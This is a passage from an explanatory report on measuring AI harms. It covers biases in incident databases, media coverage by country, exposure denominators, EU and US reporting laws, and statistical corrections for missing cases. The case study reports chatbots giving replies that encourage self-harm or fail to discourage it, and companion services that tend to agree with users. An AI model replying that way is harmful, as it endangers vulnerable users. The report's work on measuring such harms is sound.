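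Cases from elsewhere can get in when English-language media report them. Before 2022, the database already included a Chinese case in which a camera system publicly identified a woman as a jaywalker because her picture was on the side of a passing bus. Less widely reported cases can take years to be added. Scammers used a fake video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić in 2023, but the case entered the database only in spring 2026. By then, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), the editors were searching Balkan news sites and fact-checking services for missed cases.

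The languages covered by the OECD's monitor are harder to establish. OECD's *Event Registry data*, which describes the method used before November 2024, refers to more than 150,000 English articles a day. The current methodology gives the same number but doesn't name the languages. OECD staff have also described a system that scans 150,000 news sources and collects over a million stories a day, a description that matches neither document.

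The entries on the OECD's page suggest that its monitor covers many countries. Of the 17 newest in November 2026, six concerned the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia, three were from South Korea, and others were from Serbia, Türkiye and Bulgaria. One was about a WhatsApp scam in the Turkish province of Kocaeli. Some of these stories may have come from English editions of local newspapers, so they don't prove that the monitor processes Turkish or Korean text.

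The OECD also ranks news outlets by country, but only after its software has decided that an event belongs in the monitor. The software sorts the articles about the event by each outlet's rank in its own country and takes the top three, each from a different outlet. A language model then uses those three to write the title and summary and fill in details such as the type of harm and the country where it happened. An article from Serbia's most popular newspaper would come before one from the fortieth most popular American site, even if the American site had more readers. This keeps large American outlets from dominating the descriptions, but it can't add events from a country whose newspapers aren't in the feed.

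### Why country shares are not shares of harm

AIAAIC records a country for each case. Of its 905 entries in May 2024, 424 (46.9%) were for the United States, 59 (6.5%) for the United Kingdom, 53 (5.9%) for China and 21 (2.3%) for India, according to Agarwal and Nene.

Per person, that is more than 80 times as many cases in the United States as in India. Americans probably encountered more AI systems in those years, but a gap that large is hard to explain without a difference in inclusion probability. As with two years of one series, a gap in the records can come from a difference in exposure or in inclusion probability. If AIAAIC captured 5% of American harms and 0.5% of Indian ones, the true totals would be about 8,500 and 4,200, a twofold difference, even though the records show a twentyfold one.

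Country labels can also mislead. In AIAAIC, the label can mean either the place a case originated or the place it mainly affected, and 26 entries are labelled "USA; Global". In the OECD's monitor, an entry labelled "China" in November 2026 concerned Western officials' worries about Chinese port technology, some of it in ports overseas. A list that assigns cases to the developer's home country will give the United States a large share wherever the victims live.

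The gap is widest for Africa. Iradukunda (2026), in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, calculated that African countries accounted for about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD's monitor and 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026. Africa has about 18% of the world's population. The AI Incident Database, which is edited by hand, has the higher share, possibly because its editors deliberately search African news sources and fact-checking services.

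According to Iradukunda, diffuse harms and harms inside institutions go unnoticed in Africa because few people there monitor AI harm. Iradukunda does not blame the databases, which depend on harms becoming public. Most of their African cases are deepfakes, scams and fraud, which are easier to spot. Iradukunda also cites research showing that AI models are more likely to give dangerous answers in languages with little training data, many of them African. The places with the fewest sources in the databases, and so the lowest recorded shares, could then have the most harm per conversation.

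To compare countries, researchers would need to estimate the probability that a harm in each one enters the database. They could start from a list of harms that doesn't depend on the press, such as court judgments or police records of crashes, and check how many of its cases are in the database. They would have to assign cases by where the victims were and allow for how much people in each country use AI. Each estimate would apply only to the kind of harm on the list, because a country with thorough crash records may have no records of unfair hiring software.

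### What news outlets cover in different countries

News outlets in different countries cover different AI risks, even when they publish in English. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared outlets in six countries. The researchers collected links to English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024, and could download 31,252 of the 178,172 that came from established news sites. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 12,385 articles that described a negative effect of AI and sorted the effects into seven categories of risk. On a test set of 300 effects, its categories closely matched the researchers' own (F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect).

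The table shows the share of each country's articles that covered the three most common categories. An article can count in more than one.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
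| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

The differences between countries were statistically significant in every category except privacy and security. They could reflect different harms or different editorial priorities, and it isn't possible to tell which from the articles alone. Allaham and colleagues suggest that South Africa's emphasis on socioeconomic harm may come from the importance of social justice in its public life, which would be a difference in priorities.

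American outlets also differed by political leaning. Using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, the researchers found that 43.1% of articles from right-wing outlets covered malicious use, compared with 36.2% from left-wing ones. For discrimination and toxic content, the figures were 36.1% and 24.9%. Right-wing outlets covered socioeconomic harm least, at 25.7%.

Right-wing and left-wing outlets also covered quite different stories within the same category. Under discrimination, right-wing outlets reported that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. If a database's contributors read mostly one side's outlets, the database will collect mostly the cases that side reports.

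The other study has a wider sample and rougher measurements. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) started with 1.2 million English-language articles from the same period. They dropped minor and unrated sites and articles they couldn't download, which left 42,853 articles from 27 countries. Of these, 16,312 described negative effects. About half (50.6%) covered risks to society, such as job losses and political manipulation, and 32.9% covered legal risks and rights. Only 7.2% covered existential risk and 1.9% environmental risk.

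All six regions had the same top two categories, with some differences further down:

- Risks to society appeared in 55.6% of African articles and 43.0% of Middle Eastern ones.
- Harmful content, such as sexual deepfakes, appeared in 15.6% of Middle Eastern articles and 6.2% of Asian ones.
- Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of European articles, and African outlets covered it least.

Worldwide, right-wing outlets covered existential risk more often than left-wing ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental risk less often (0.7% against 2.4%).

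Small gaps in these figures mean little. GPT-4o scored only 0.60 when the researchers tested its sorting, so they reported only the six of twelve categories in which it found at least 70% of the relevant cases. Some groups were also very small, with 25 articles from right-wing outlets in Asia and one from left-wing outlets in the Middle East.

Both studies have the bias they set out to examine, since they include only free-to-read English articles and neither covers Latin America. English-language newspapers in India or South Africa serve only part of the population. The two samples also overlap heavily, so the studies' agreement on the broad ranking of risks is weak confirmation of that ranking. Allaham and colleagues suspect that the regions look so alike because of pressures common to the English-language press, such as shared ideas of what makes news.

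### Chinese and other non-Western models

Language affects model trackers less than incident databases, because leading Chinese developers want foreign researchers to notice their work. Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish technical reports in English and post their models on Hugging Face, where Epoch AI's staff check the most-downloaded models. A Chinese company that sells a closed model only to domestic customers is much easier to miss. When Epoch AI searched for every model above 10^25 FLOP, it reviewed the releases of seven companies in full, and only one of them, ByteDance, was Chinese.

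Epoch AI's notability criteria include citation counts, and its sources for these probably miss many citations in Chinese-language journals. This matters little for researchers who publish at the large international conferences. A model can also qualify by setting a record on a recognised benchmark, which needs 100 citations. Chinese-language tests such as C-Eval have far more than that, so this criterion is a smaller obstacle for Chinese models. A test in a language with fewer researchers might not reach 100, and a model that set a record on it would be harder to list.

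The cost criterion could become a larger problem, because its minimum is now 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, and American companies train the most expensive models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's video model cost $5 million to $51 million, well above the old minimum of $1 million. Once the most expensive model passes $500 million, a model at the low end of that range would no longer qualify. If American spending grows faster than Chinese spending, the rule will exclude more Chinese models each year, unless they qualify through users, citations or a record.

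Uneven coverage also affects counts of AI models by country. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index, which uses Epoch AI's data, counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and 3 from European ones. If, hypothetically, the data included 80% of the American models that met the criteria and 50% of the Chinese ones, the true numbers would be 50 and 30, and the ratio of American to Chinese models would fall from 2.7 to 1.7. If Epoch's staff later found more Chinese models, China would appear to catch up faster than it really had.

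China's official register of generative AI services could help measure the gap. Companies must register these services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, before offering them to the public. The regulator reported 302 registered services at the end of 2024, of which 238 were new that year. The number of new services is about 16 times the number of Chinese notable models for 2024, but the comparison is unfair to Epoch AI because the register lists services of every size and has no notability test. It would be better to identify the registered companies that train their own large models and check how many of those models the tracker includes.

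These gaps matter much less for the global compute frontier, because a running top-N list needs only the largest models. On leaderboards, language affects models' scores more than whether they are listed. More than half of Arena's prompts were in English in January 2025, so a model that is unusually good in Chinese gets limited credit for it in the overall ranking.

### How wider coverage changes a trend

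A database that starts searching in more languages will record more cases even if the number of harms stays the same. Suppose AI causes 2,000 harms every year, half of them in countries that the English-language press covers well. The database records 10% of that half and, at first, 1% of the rest. Its editors then start searching in other languages and raise the 1% to 5% over four years.

| Year | Records from well-covered countries | Records from other countries | Total |
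|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| 4 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 150 |

The total rises by 36%, or about 8% a year, with no increase in harm. A forecaster might question a sudden jump, but this looks like ordinary growth. Extending it for another four years gives about 205 records, which the database could reach only by covering the other countries slightly better than the English-speaking world.

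The Balkan search shows how much one project can add. The AI Incident Database gained 109 incidents between February and April 2026. The largest group was 22 scams that used fake or manipulated media, and nine of those came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria.

The effect on the trend depends on which date an analyst uses. All nine scams count toward 2026 by date of entry, but most count toward 2023, 2024 and 2025 by date of event, which makes growth up to 2026 look slower. Our World in Data warns that its totals for past years keep changing for this reason. Searches of old news also find less than searches of current news, because articles disappear from the web or move behind paywalls, so searching in a new language will usually add more incidents to recent years than to early ones.

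Analysts can partly guard against this by keeping the sources constant. The AI Incident Database has tagged each report with its original language since 2022, so analysts can count only the incidents that have an English report. In the invented example, this gives 100 incidents every year, which is the correct trend. The count would still rise if English-language newspapers began to cover more foreign cases.

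The OECD's documentation doesn't list the languages its monitor covers, so analysts can't use it to compare counts for a fixed set of languages. If the monitor moved beyond English when it changed its method in November 2024, some of the later growth in entries comes from the new languages. Reclassifying the older entries won't remove that growth or add events that the old classifier missed.

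## Separating rates of harm from counts of incidents

Even a database that held every AI harm in every language would not show whether AI systems were becoming more dangerous. If people use AI twice as much and suffer twice as many harms, each use is as dangerous as before. To measure danger per use, an analyst also needs the exposure, the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, such as conversations held or miles driven. True cases are exposure multiplied by harm per exposure, so

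recorded cases = exposure × harm per exposure × inclusion probability

The number of recorded incidents depends on how much AI systems are used (exposure), how often that use causes harm, and what share of the harms is recorded. If any one of these doubles while the others stay the same, the count doubles, and you can't tell from the records alone which one changed. Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that no measurement problem in the field matters more than the lack of exposure figures.

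### Cars, deepfakes and hiring software

Santoro considers self-driving cars the one area of AI that largely avoids this problem, because both crashes and miles are observable. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) recorded 537 relevant crashes of automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The vehicles drove an estimated 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second. Mengesha and colleagues calculated that the rate fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.5, even though the number of crashes nearly doubled.

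The mileage figures are less certain than the crash counts. Mengesha and colleagues estimated mileage from a trade association's yearly totals and from two milestones that Waymo, the largest US operator, announced on social media. To estimate the total for all companies from Waymo's miles, they averaged Waymo's share of miles (49%) and its share of crash reports (68%). A share of crashes equals a share of miles only if Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as other companies' cars. Using 49% alone, the 2025 crash rate would be about 4.4 per million miles, and using 68% alone, about 7.5. The rate fell in either case, by between a fifth and a half.

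Santoro points out that there is no agreed way to measure exposure to deepfakes. It could mean the number of fake files, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which a fake could do damage. For investment scams, the choice can determine whether the rate of harm appears to rise or fall. Americans filed about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud with the FBI in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. The number of American adults online has barely changed since 2023, so complaints per internet user rose by about half. If scammers doubled their attempts, complaints per attempt fell by about a quarter. Nobody counts the attempts, and the FBI figures also include scams without deepfakes.

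The number of companies using hiring software is a misleading denominator for the rate of discrimination. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. That share can hardly grow, so if discrimination cases rose, the rate per company would rise too, even if employers were simply screening more applicants. The useful denominator is the number of hiring decisions that AI influences, but employers don't have to disclose it and software vendors don't report it.

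### Three denominators for health care

Hospitals already track adverse events, but Santoro describes three ways to count exposure to AI: by every output the software produces, including those no clinician sees; by decisions in which the software makes a recommendation and a clinician responds; or by patient encounters in which any AI system is running.

Suppose a hospital links 20 adverse outcomes to AI in one year and 30 in the next. It treats the same number of patients in both years, but in the second its doctors consult AI software more often and a new monitoring system produces many more outputs.

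| What the hospital counts | Year 1 | Year 2 | Adverse outcomes per 100,000, year 1 | Adverse outcomes per 100,000, year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient encounters | 10,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 300 | +50% |
| AI-assisted decisions | 30,000 | 45,000 | 67 | 67 | none |
| Software outputs | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 2 | 0.75 | −63% |

The hospital could cut its rate per output just by installing software that produces more outputs. Decisions are probably the best of the three denominators because they are where the software affects treatment, but most electronic health records don't mark which decisions involved AI. Encounters are the easiest to estimate, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as a decisive one.

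None of these rates shows that AI caused the outcomes. Researchers would have to compare these patients with similar patients treated without AI to establish that. Santoro also wants separate rates by race, gender and insurance status, since an overall rate can fall while the rate for one group rises.

### From a question to a classification

Analysts using the framework of Mengesha and colleagues must choose the denominator before they look at any data. They write a monitoring question with four parts, abbreviated as SORT: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. For the car crashes, the subject is autonomous vehicles, the opportunity is a million miles on US public roads, the risk event is a crash that causes injury or property damage, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

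The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence:

1. Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as crash filings.
2. A combination of partial sources. Incident databases supply a minimum for the harm.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. Abstention, if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

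The result is only as certain as the weaker of the two estimates. The harm then falls into one of four categories, depending on the trends.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. A computer draws thousands of random values within these limits and classifies each draw, or marks it unclassifiable if either trend changes by less than about 5%.

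The categories describe the direction in which a harm is changing but not its scale. A harm can be "mitigating" while the number of victims grows, if exposure grows faster.

### Chatbots and self-harm

In their main case study, Mengesha and colleagues examine conversations in which American users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They define the risk event as a reply that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it, and they compare 2024 with 2025.

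The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. Only six of those 12 were individual cases. Three were reports of safety tests, and three were general stories, including one about a statement by OpenAI. Most such conversations are private, so Mengesha and colleagues used the entries only as a minimum and estimated the totals in three steps.

The estimate starts with ChatGPT's weekly users, about 18% of whom are American, and scales up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. This gives 34 million American chatbot users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate gives an exposure of about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The estimated share of bad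 replies, based on OpenAI's tests of its own models, is 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Conversations about self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful replies per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

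Harm per exposure fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level. (Mengesha and colleagues print the division upside down, as 3/1.7, but their result of 0.55 corresponds to 1.7/3.) On these estimates, the database's sixfold increase is the product of a threefold rise in exposure, this fall in harm per exposure, and a 3.6-fold rise in entries per harmful conversation. The last factor doesn't reflect publicity alone, because most of the individual cases involve a death or an injury, and these could have become more or less common among harmful conversations.

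With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the classifier gives a 58.6% weight to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating. The random draws alone would be roughly 82% mitigating, 14% escalating and 4% unclassifiable, but the method moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is in doubt.

The classifier also treats errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, even though Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the rate of bad replies. If they overestimated the number of conversations, they overestimated harm by the same proportion, and the error cancels in the ratio. If the classifier instead drew exposure once and multiplied it by an uncertain rate of bad replies, with the same total uncertainty in harm, the result would be about 80% mitigating, 15% unclassifiable and 5% escalating.

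### How far OpenAI's figures can stretch

The fall in harm per exposure depends entirely on the rates of bad replies, and all of those rates come from OpenAI. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved the same way. ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so this assumption matters more for 2025 than for 2024.

If the other chatbots gave bad replies 60% of the time in both years, and ChatGPT's share was 60% for all of 2025, the average for that year would be 0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 60% = 44%. Harm per exposure would still have fallen to 0.73 of its 2024 level. The other chatbots would have had to reply badly in every such conversation in 2025 to cancel the improvement.

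That calculation assumes that conversations about self-harm are equally common on every platform, which is doubtful. Companion services such as Character.AI, which let users talk to invented personalities, are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with the user. Most of the well-known deaths in which chatbots allegedly played a part involve teenagers. If the other services replied badly 90% of the time, and ChatGPT's share of conversations about self-harm fell from 50% to 20%, the overall rate of bad replies would rise from 75% to 79%. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers or companion services separately.

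OpenAI's percentages have weaknesses of their own:

- OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations. Models probably do better in ordinary ones, so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million harmful replies are probably too high.
- OpenAI published no results for models older than GPT-4o, so the 60% for early 2024 is an extrapolation backwards.
- The entire improvement dates from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Without it, harmful replies would have tripled to 7.2 million and harm per exposure would have stayed flat.
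- Models handle self-harm worse in long conversations, and some users choose older models.

The 0.15% figure is less of a problem for the trend. Mengesha and colleagues applied this single estimate, from late 2025, to both years. If a smaller share of users discussed self-harm with chatbots in 2024, exposure and harm both grew faster than the table shows, but their ratio stays the same.

### Why cyberattacks could not be classified

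Mengesha and colleagues asked how many financial firms with at least 1,000 employees suffered a data breach after an attack that used AI. Their main source was Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Recorded breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 in the year to October 2024 to 1,300 in the year to October 2025, while those at large firms fell from 117 to 50. Most of the records didn't include firm size, and the organisations that supply Verizon's data change from year to year, so it was unclear whether breaches at large firms had risen or fallen. No source recorded whether the attackers had used AI.

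Exposure was even harder to measure, since it would have to include failed attacks. Of the incidents Verizon recorded at large firms, about 87% were breaches in the earlier year and 96% in the later one. Attackers surely fail more often than these figures imply. Large financial firms have to disclose breaches but can deal with failed attacks privately, so the data contain mostly successful attacks. A success rate calculated from such data would stay close to 100% however good the firms' defences became.

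The number of firms that attackers could target is easier to estimate, at 1,500 to 2,500, but it does not measure how often they are attacked. Mengesha and colleagues therefore abstained on both harm and exposure. They also abstained on deepfake investment scams and on wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, leaving two of the five harms classified. A company or regulator had published useful figures on those two, so a list of classified harms would itself be a selected sample.

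### What the reporting laws require

Laws can make companies report harms that they would otherwise keep quiet about. This improves disclosure, one of the six stages between a harm and a database entry, but only for the companies and harms that the laws cover.

| Rule | Who must report | What they report | Who receives it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | August 2025 |
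| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National authorities, or in some cases the AI Office | In practice, probably December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | A few frontier developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches, loss of control | State government | Signed September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A few frontier developers | Much the same as in California | State government | January 2027 |
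| US crash reporting | Specified makers and operators of automated vehicles | Crashes above a set severity | NHTSA | 2021 |

Only the crash reports give outsiders a usable count. Wei and Heim note that California must set up a hotline for the public, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, neither state law requires public disclosure, and the EU has no mandate to combine or publish the reports it receives. Regulators could therefore receive thousands of incident reports under the AI Act and the state laws without any of them entering the data that forecasters use.

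*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) also lists such laws in China and South Korea, which Mengesha and colleagues leave out. China's 2023 rule requires companies to report illegal content, so its reports would measure what the state prohibits better than they measure harm.

### Which EU dates moved

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The stand-alone systems include software used in employment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

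Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, a date the amendment did not change. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that define them, so providers probably have nothing to report under it until December 2027. Santoro's article and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) both give August 2026 as the start date because they predate the amendment. The amendment did not postpone the duty in Article 55, which has applied since 2 August 2025 under *Article 113*, the AI Act's timetable.

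The amendment also changed who receives some reports. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, or whose high-risk system is part of a very large online platform, will generally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows this change.

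The exemption for older systems will distort the early trend in incident reports. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the rules cover 10% of the hiring systems in use in 2028 and 40% in 2030, reports will quadruple even with no increase in harm.

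### Biases that remain under mandatory reporting

A company can report only the harms it knows about. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident once it has established a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may never learn that its hiring software rejected someone unfairly. The provider also makes the first judgement about whether its product was to blame.

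Reporting rules that cover only "serious" incidents leave out less severe harms. Mengesha and colleagues think the EU's definition excludes many harms that most people would call serious, and the state laws set a much higher threshold. With a fixed threshold, the number of reports can grow faster than the number of harms if the typical harm becomes more severe. Duplicates can also inflate totals. NHTSA warns that its data may contain several reports of one crash, because more than one company reported it or a company filed an update.

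Wei and Heim found that reporting systems meant to help an industry learn from accidents seldom work well for punishing companies too, since people are less willing to report to an agency that can fine them. American aviation separates learning from enforcement by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run a confidential reporting system.

Aviation also shows how complete reporting can become. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator's systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. One central system supplies most of the reports, and at least ten others contribute. AI harms are more scattered and harder to recognise than these collisions, so relying on developers alone to report them would probably miss a much larger share.

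Better incident reports still won't provide exposure data, because a report describes a case where something went wrong, and exposure is mostly made up of cases where nothing did. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for the OECD, seven of them mandatory, to help countries report incidents in the same way. They include the date, the type of harm and the AI system involved. Santoro notes that this work has not solved the denominator problem either.

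Article 72 of the AI Act may be a better way to collect exposure data. It requires providers of high-risk systems to gather data on how their systems perform for as long as they are in use, and the Commission must publish a template for the providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. If the template asked for the number of decisions each system had influenced, regulators could calculate reported incidents per decision. Forecasters could do the same only if regulators published both figures.

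## Statistical corrections and their assumptions

Exposure figures would show how often AI systems had the chance to cause harm, but analysts would still have to allow for unrecorded harms. Statisticians have developed several methods for handling missing cases, mostly for surveys, economics and public health. Each method relies on an assumption about the missing cases, and a wrong assumption can make an estimate worse than no correction.

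### Weighting by inclusion probability

If a case had a 20% chance of entering a dataset, there were probably about five such cases for each one on record. Inverse probability weighting therefore counts each recorded case 1/*p* times, where *p* is its inclusion probability:

estimated total = Σ 1/*p*

estimated mean = Σ (*y*/*p*) / Σ (1/*p*)

Here *y* is the quantity under study, such as the logarithm of training compute. Suppose a tracker holds 60 large models from one year, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, and 20 small ones trained with 10^23. Large models had a 90% chance of inclusion and small ones 20%. The unweighted average of the logarithms is 24.5. Weighting each model by the inverse of its chance of inclusion makes the large models count as about 67 and the small ones as 100, which lowers the average to 23.8. The unweighted average therefore overstates the typical model's compute by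 a factor of five.

An analyst needs only the relative probabilities to estimate an average or a growth rate. If the true probabilities in the example were 45% and 10%, the estimated number of models would double but the average would still be 23.8.

Arena can reweight its votes to correct for unequal sampling because it decides how often each model appears in battles. For most AI data, nobody knows how likely each item was to be included, and estimating this requires a nearly complete list from another source. Such a list exists for self-driving cars in California, where companies must report collisions to the state. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used these reports to check the AI Incident Database. The phases of risk inferred from the database agreed with those from the mandatory reports hardly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1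 is perfect agreement). Matching individual crashes across the two sources would give the share that the database includes.

Very small probabilities make the method unstable. In the earlier invented example, an unfair rejection by hiring software had a 0.06% chance of entering a database, so each recorded rejection represents about 1,600. Six records give an estimate of roughly 9,500, close to the true 10,000. If the database had happened to contain three or nine records, the estimate would have been about 4,800 or 14,300.

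Weighting can't correct for models that have zero probability of being included in the dataset. A model that its developer never announces can't enter a tracker, so no listed model can stand in for it, and the weighted total omits it with no sign that it is missing.

Zero selection probabilities arise in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It merges the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into 9,001 incidents but matches only 1,901 to filings, mostly because the rest involve no company that files with the SEC. Malicious use makes up 43% of all the incidents and 8% of the matched ones. Weighting each matched case of malicious use by about five would restore the original mix. But the records name no responsible organisation for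 1,706 of the 3,828 cases of malicious use, so those had no chance of a match. Weighting would therefore use a few cases involving listed companies to represent scams by unknown criminals.

Standardisation, a related method, gives several groups the same mix of cases before comparing them. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, applied it to 487 records of failures and security flaws in AI agents, systems that act through tools. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems. Much of this gap reflects how the events became public. Most of the assistant records are security flaws that researchers found and demonstrated, while the autonomous group contains many more failures from real use.

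When Kumar and colleagues reweighted every group to match the full registry's mix of disclosure routes, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. They caution that the registry's mix is itself a product of selection, and some of the reweighted combinations contained only one or two records. The adjusted figures are therefore a check on the raw comparison and don't measure the risk of using either kind of system.

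### Heckman's two steps and truncated regression

Heckman's method estimates the inclusion probabilities from the data and allows them to depend on the missing value itself. It needs some information about the missing cases, so it suits AI models without a compute figure, because Epoch AI still knows their release dates and developers. It can't correct for incidents that never reached a database.

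1. For all the models, with or without a compute figure, the analyst fits an equation for the probability that the figure is known: *p* = Φ(γ₀ + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + …). The *z* terms are facts available for every model, and Φ is the area under the normal curve.
2. For each model with a known figure, the analyst calculates λ, the inverse Mills ratio, from *p* and adds it to the trend equation: log compute = *a* + *bt* + θλ + error.

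The coefficient θ equals ρσ, where σ is the spread of compute around the trend and ρ is the correlation between having more compute than expected and being more likely than expected to have a known compute figure. If developers tend to hide their largest training runs, ρ is negative.

Suppose true compute grows fivefold a year, σ is 1, ρ is −0.5, and the share of models with known compute falls from 90% to 40% over five years. λ rises from 0.20 to 0.97, so the recorded average is too low by 0.10 at the start and by 0.48 at the end. Recorded compute then grows 4.2-fold a year instead of fivefold. Adding λ to the equation removes the error if the regression can estimate θ.

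Estimating θ is the hard part. Two yearly averages can't determine three unknowns (*a*, *b* and θ), and extra years add little if disclosure falls steadily, because λ then rises almost linearly with the date. In that case, the regression can separate falling disclosure from slower growth only through the slight curve in λ, which comes from the assumption that the errors are normal.

Heckman's method works best with a variable that affects inclusion but not the outcome. A conference's rule that authors must report their hardware might be one. Suppose that in one year compute figures are known for 90% of models at such a conference and 40% of other models, and that both groups use the same compute on average. With θ at −0.5, the conference models will appear about 2.4 times as large, because fewer of their biggest training runs are missing. Dividing that gap, 0.385 on the logarithmic scale,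 by the difference in λ gives θ. But companies often launch their largest models as products without submitting a paper, so the two groups probably differ in true size too, which would make the estimate of θ wrong.

Truncated regression suits lists with a strict numerical cut-off, and it needs no information about the excluded cases. It relies on the shape of the distribution above the cut-off. Each listed model contributes the quantity

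φ((*y* − *a* − *bt*)/σ) / (σ × [1 − Φ((*c* − *a* − *bt*)/σ)])

where *c* is the cut-off and the term in square brackets is the chance that a model from that year clears it. A computer finds the values of *a*, *b* and σ that make the product of these quantities as large as possible. In the earlier example with a floor at 10^23 FLOP, the listed models averaged 23.53 in year 0 and 24.29 in year 4. With σ at 1, only true means of 22 and 24 could produce those averages, so the method recovers the true slope of 0.5 in place of the observed 0.19.

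The recovery depends on the errors being normal. Suppose that, above the floor, compute instead follows a power law, so that the number of models falls by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in size. The logarithms then have an exponential tail, which has the same shape above any floor. The logarithms of the listed models could average 23.53 whether the typical model used 10^22 FLOP or 10^20. Records from years when the typical model is below the floor would contain no information about how far below it is, and the regression's estimate would come from the assumed normal curve. With a few dozen models, a normal tail is hard to tell from an exponential one.

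### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. The same arithmetic works for two incomplete lists of the same events:

total ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of cases on both. Suppose two databases hold 300 and 500 incidents and share 60, so the smaller one contains 12% of the incidents in the larger one. If it also contains 12% of all incidents, there are 2,500 in total. The two databases together hold 740, so about 1,760 are in neither.

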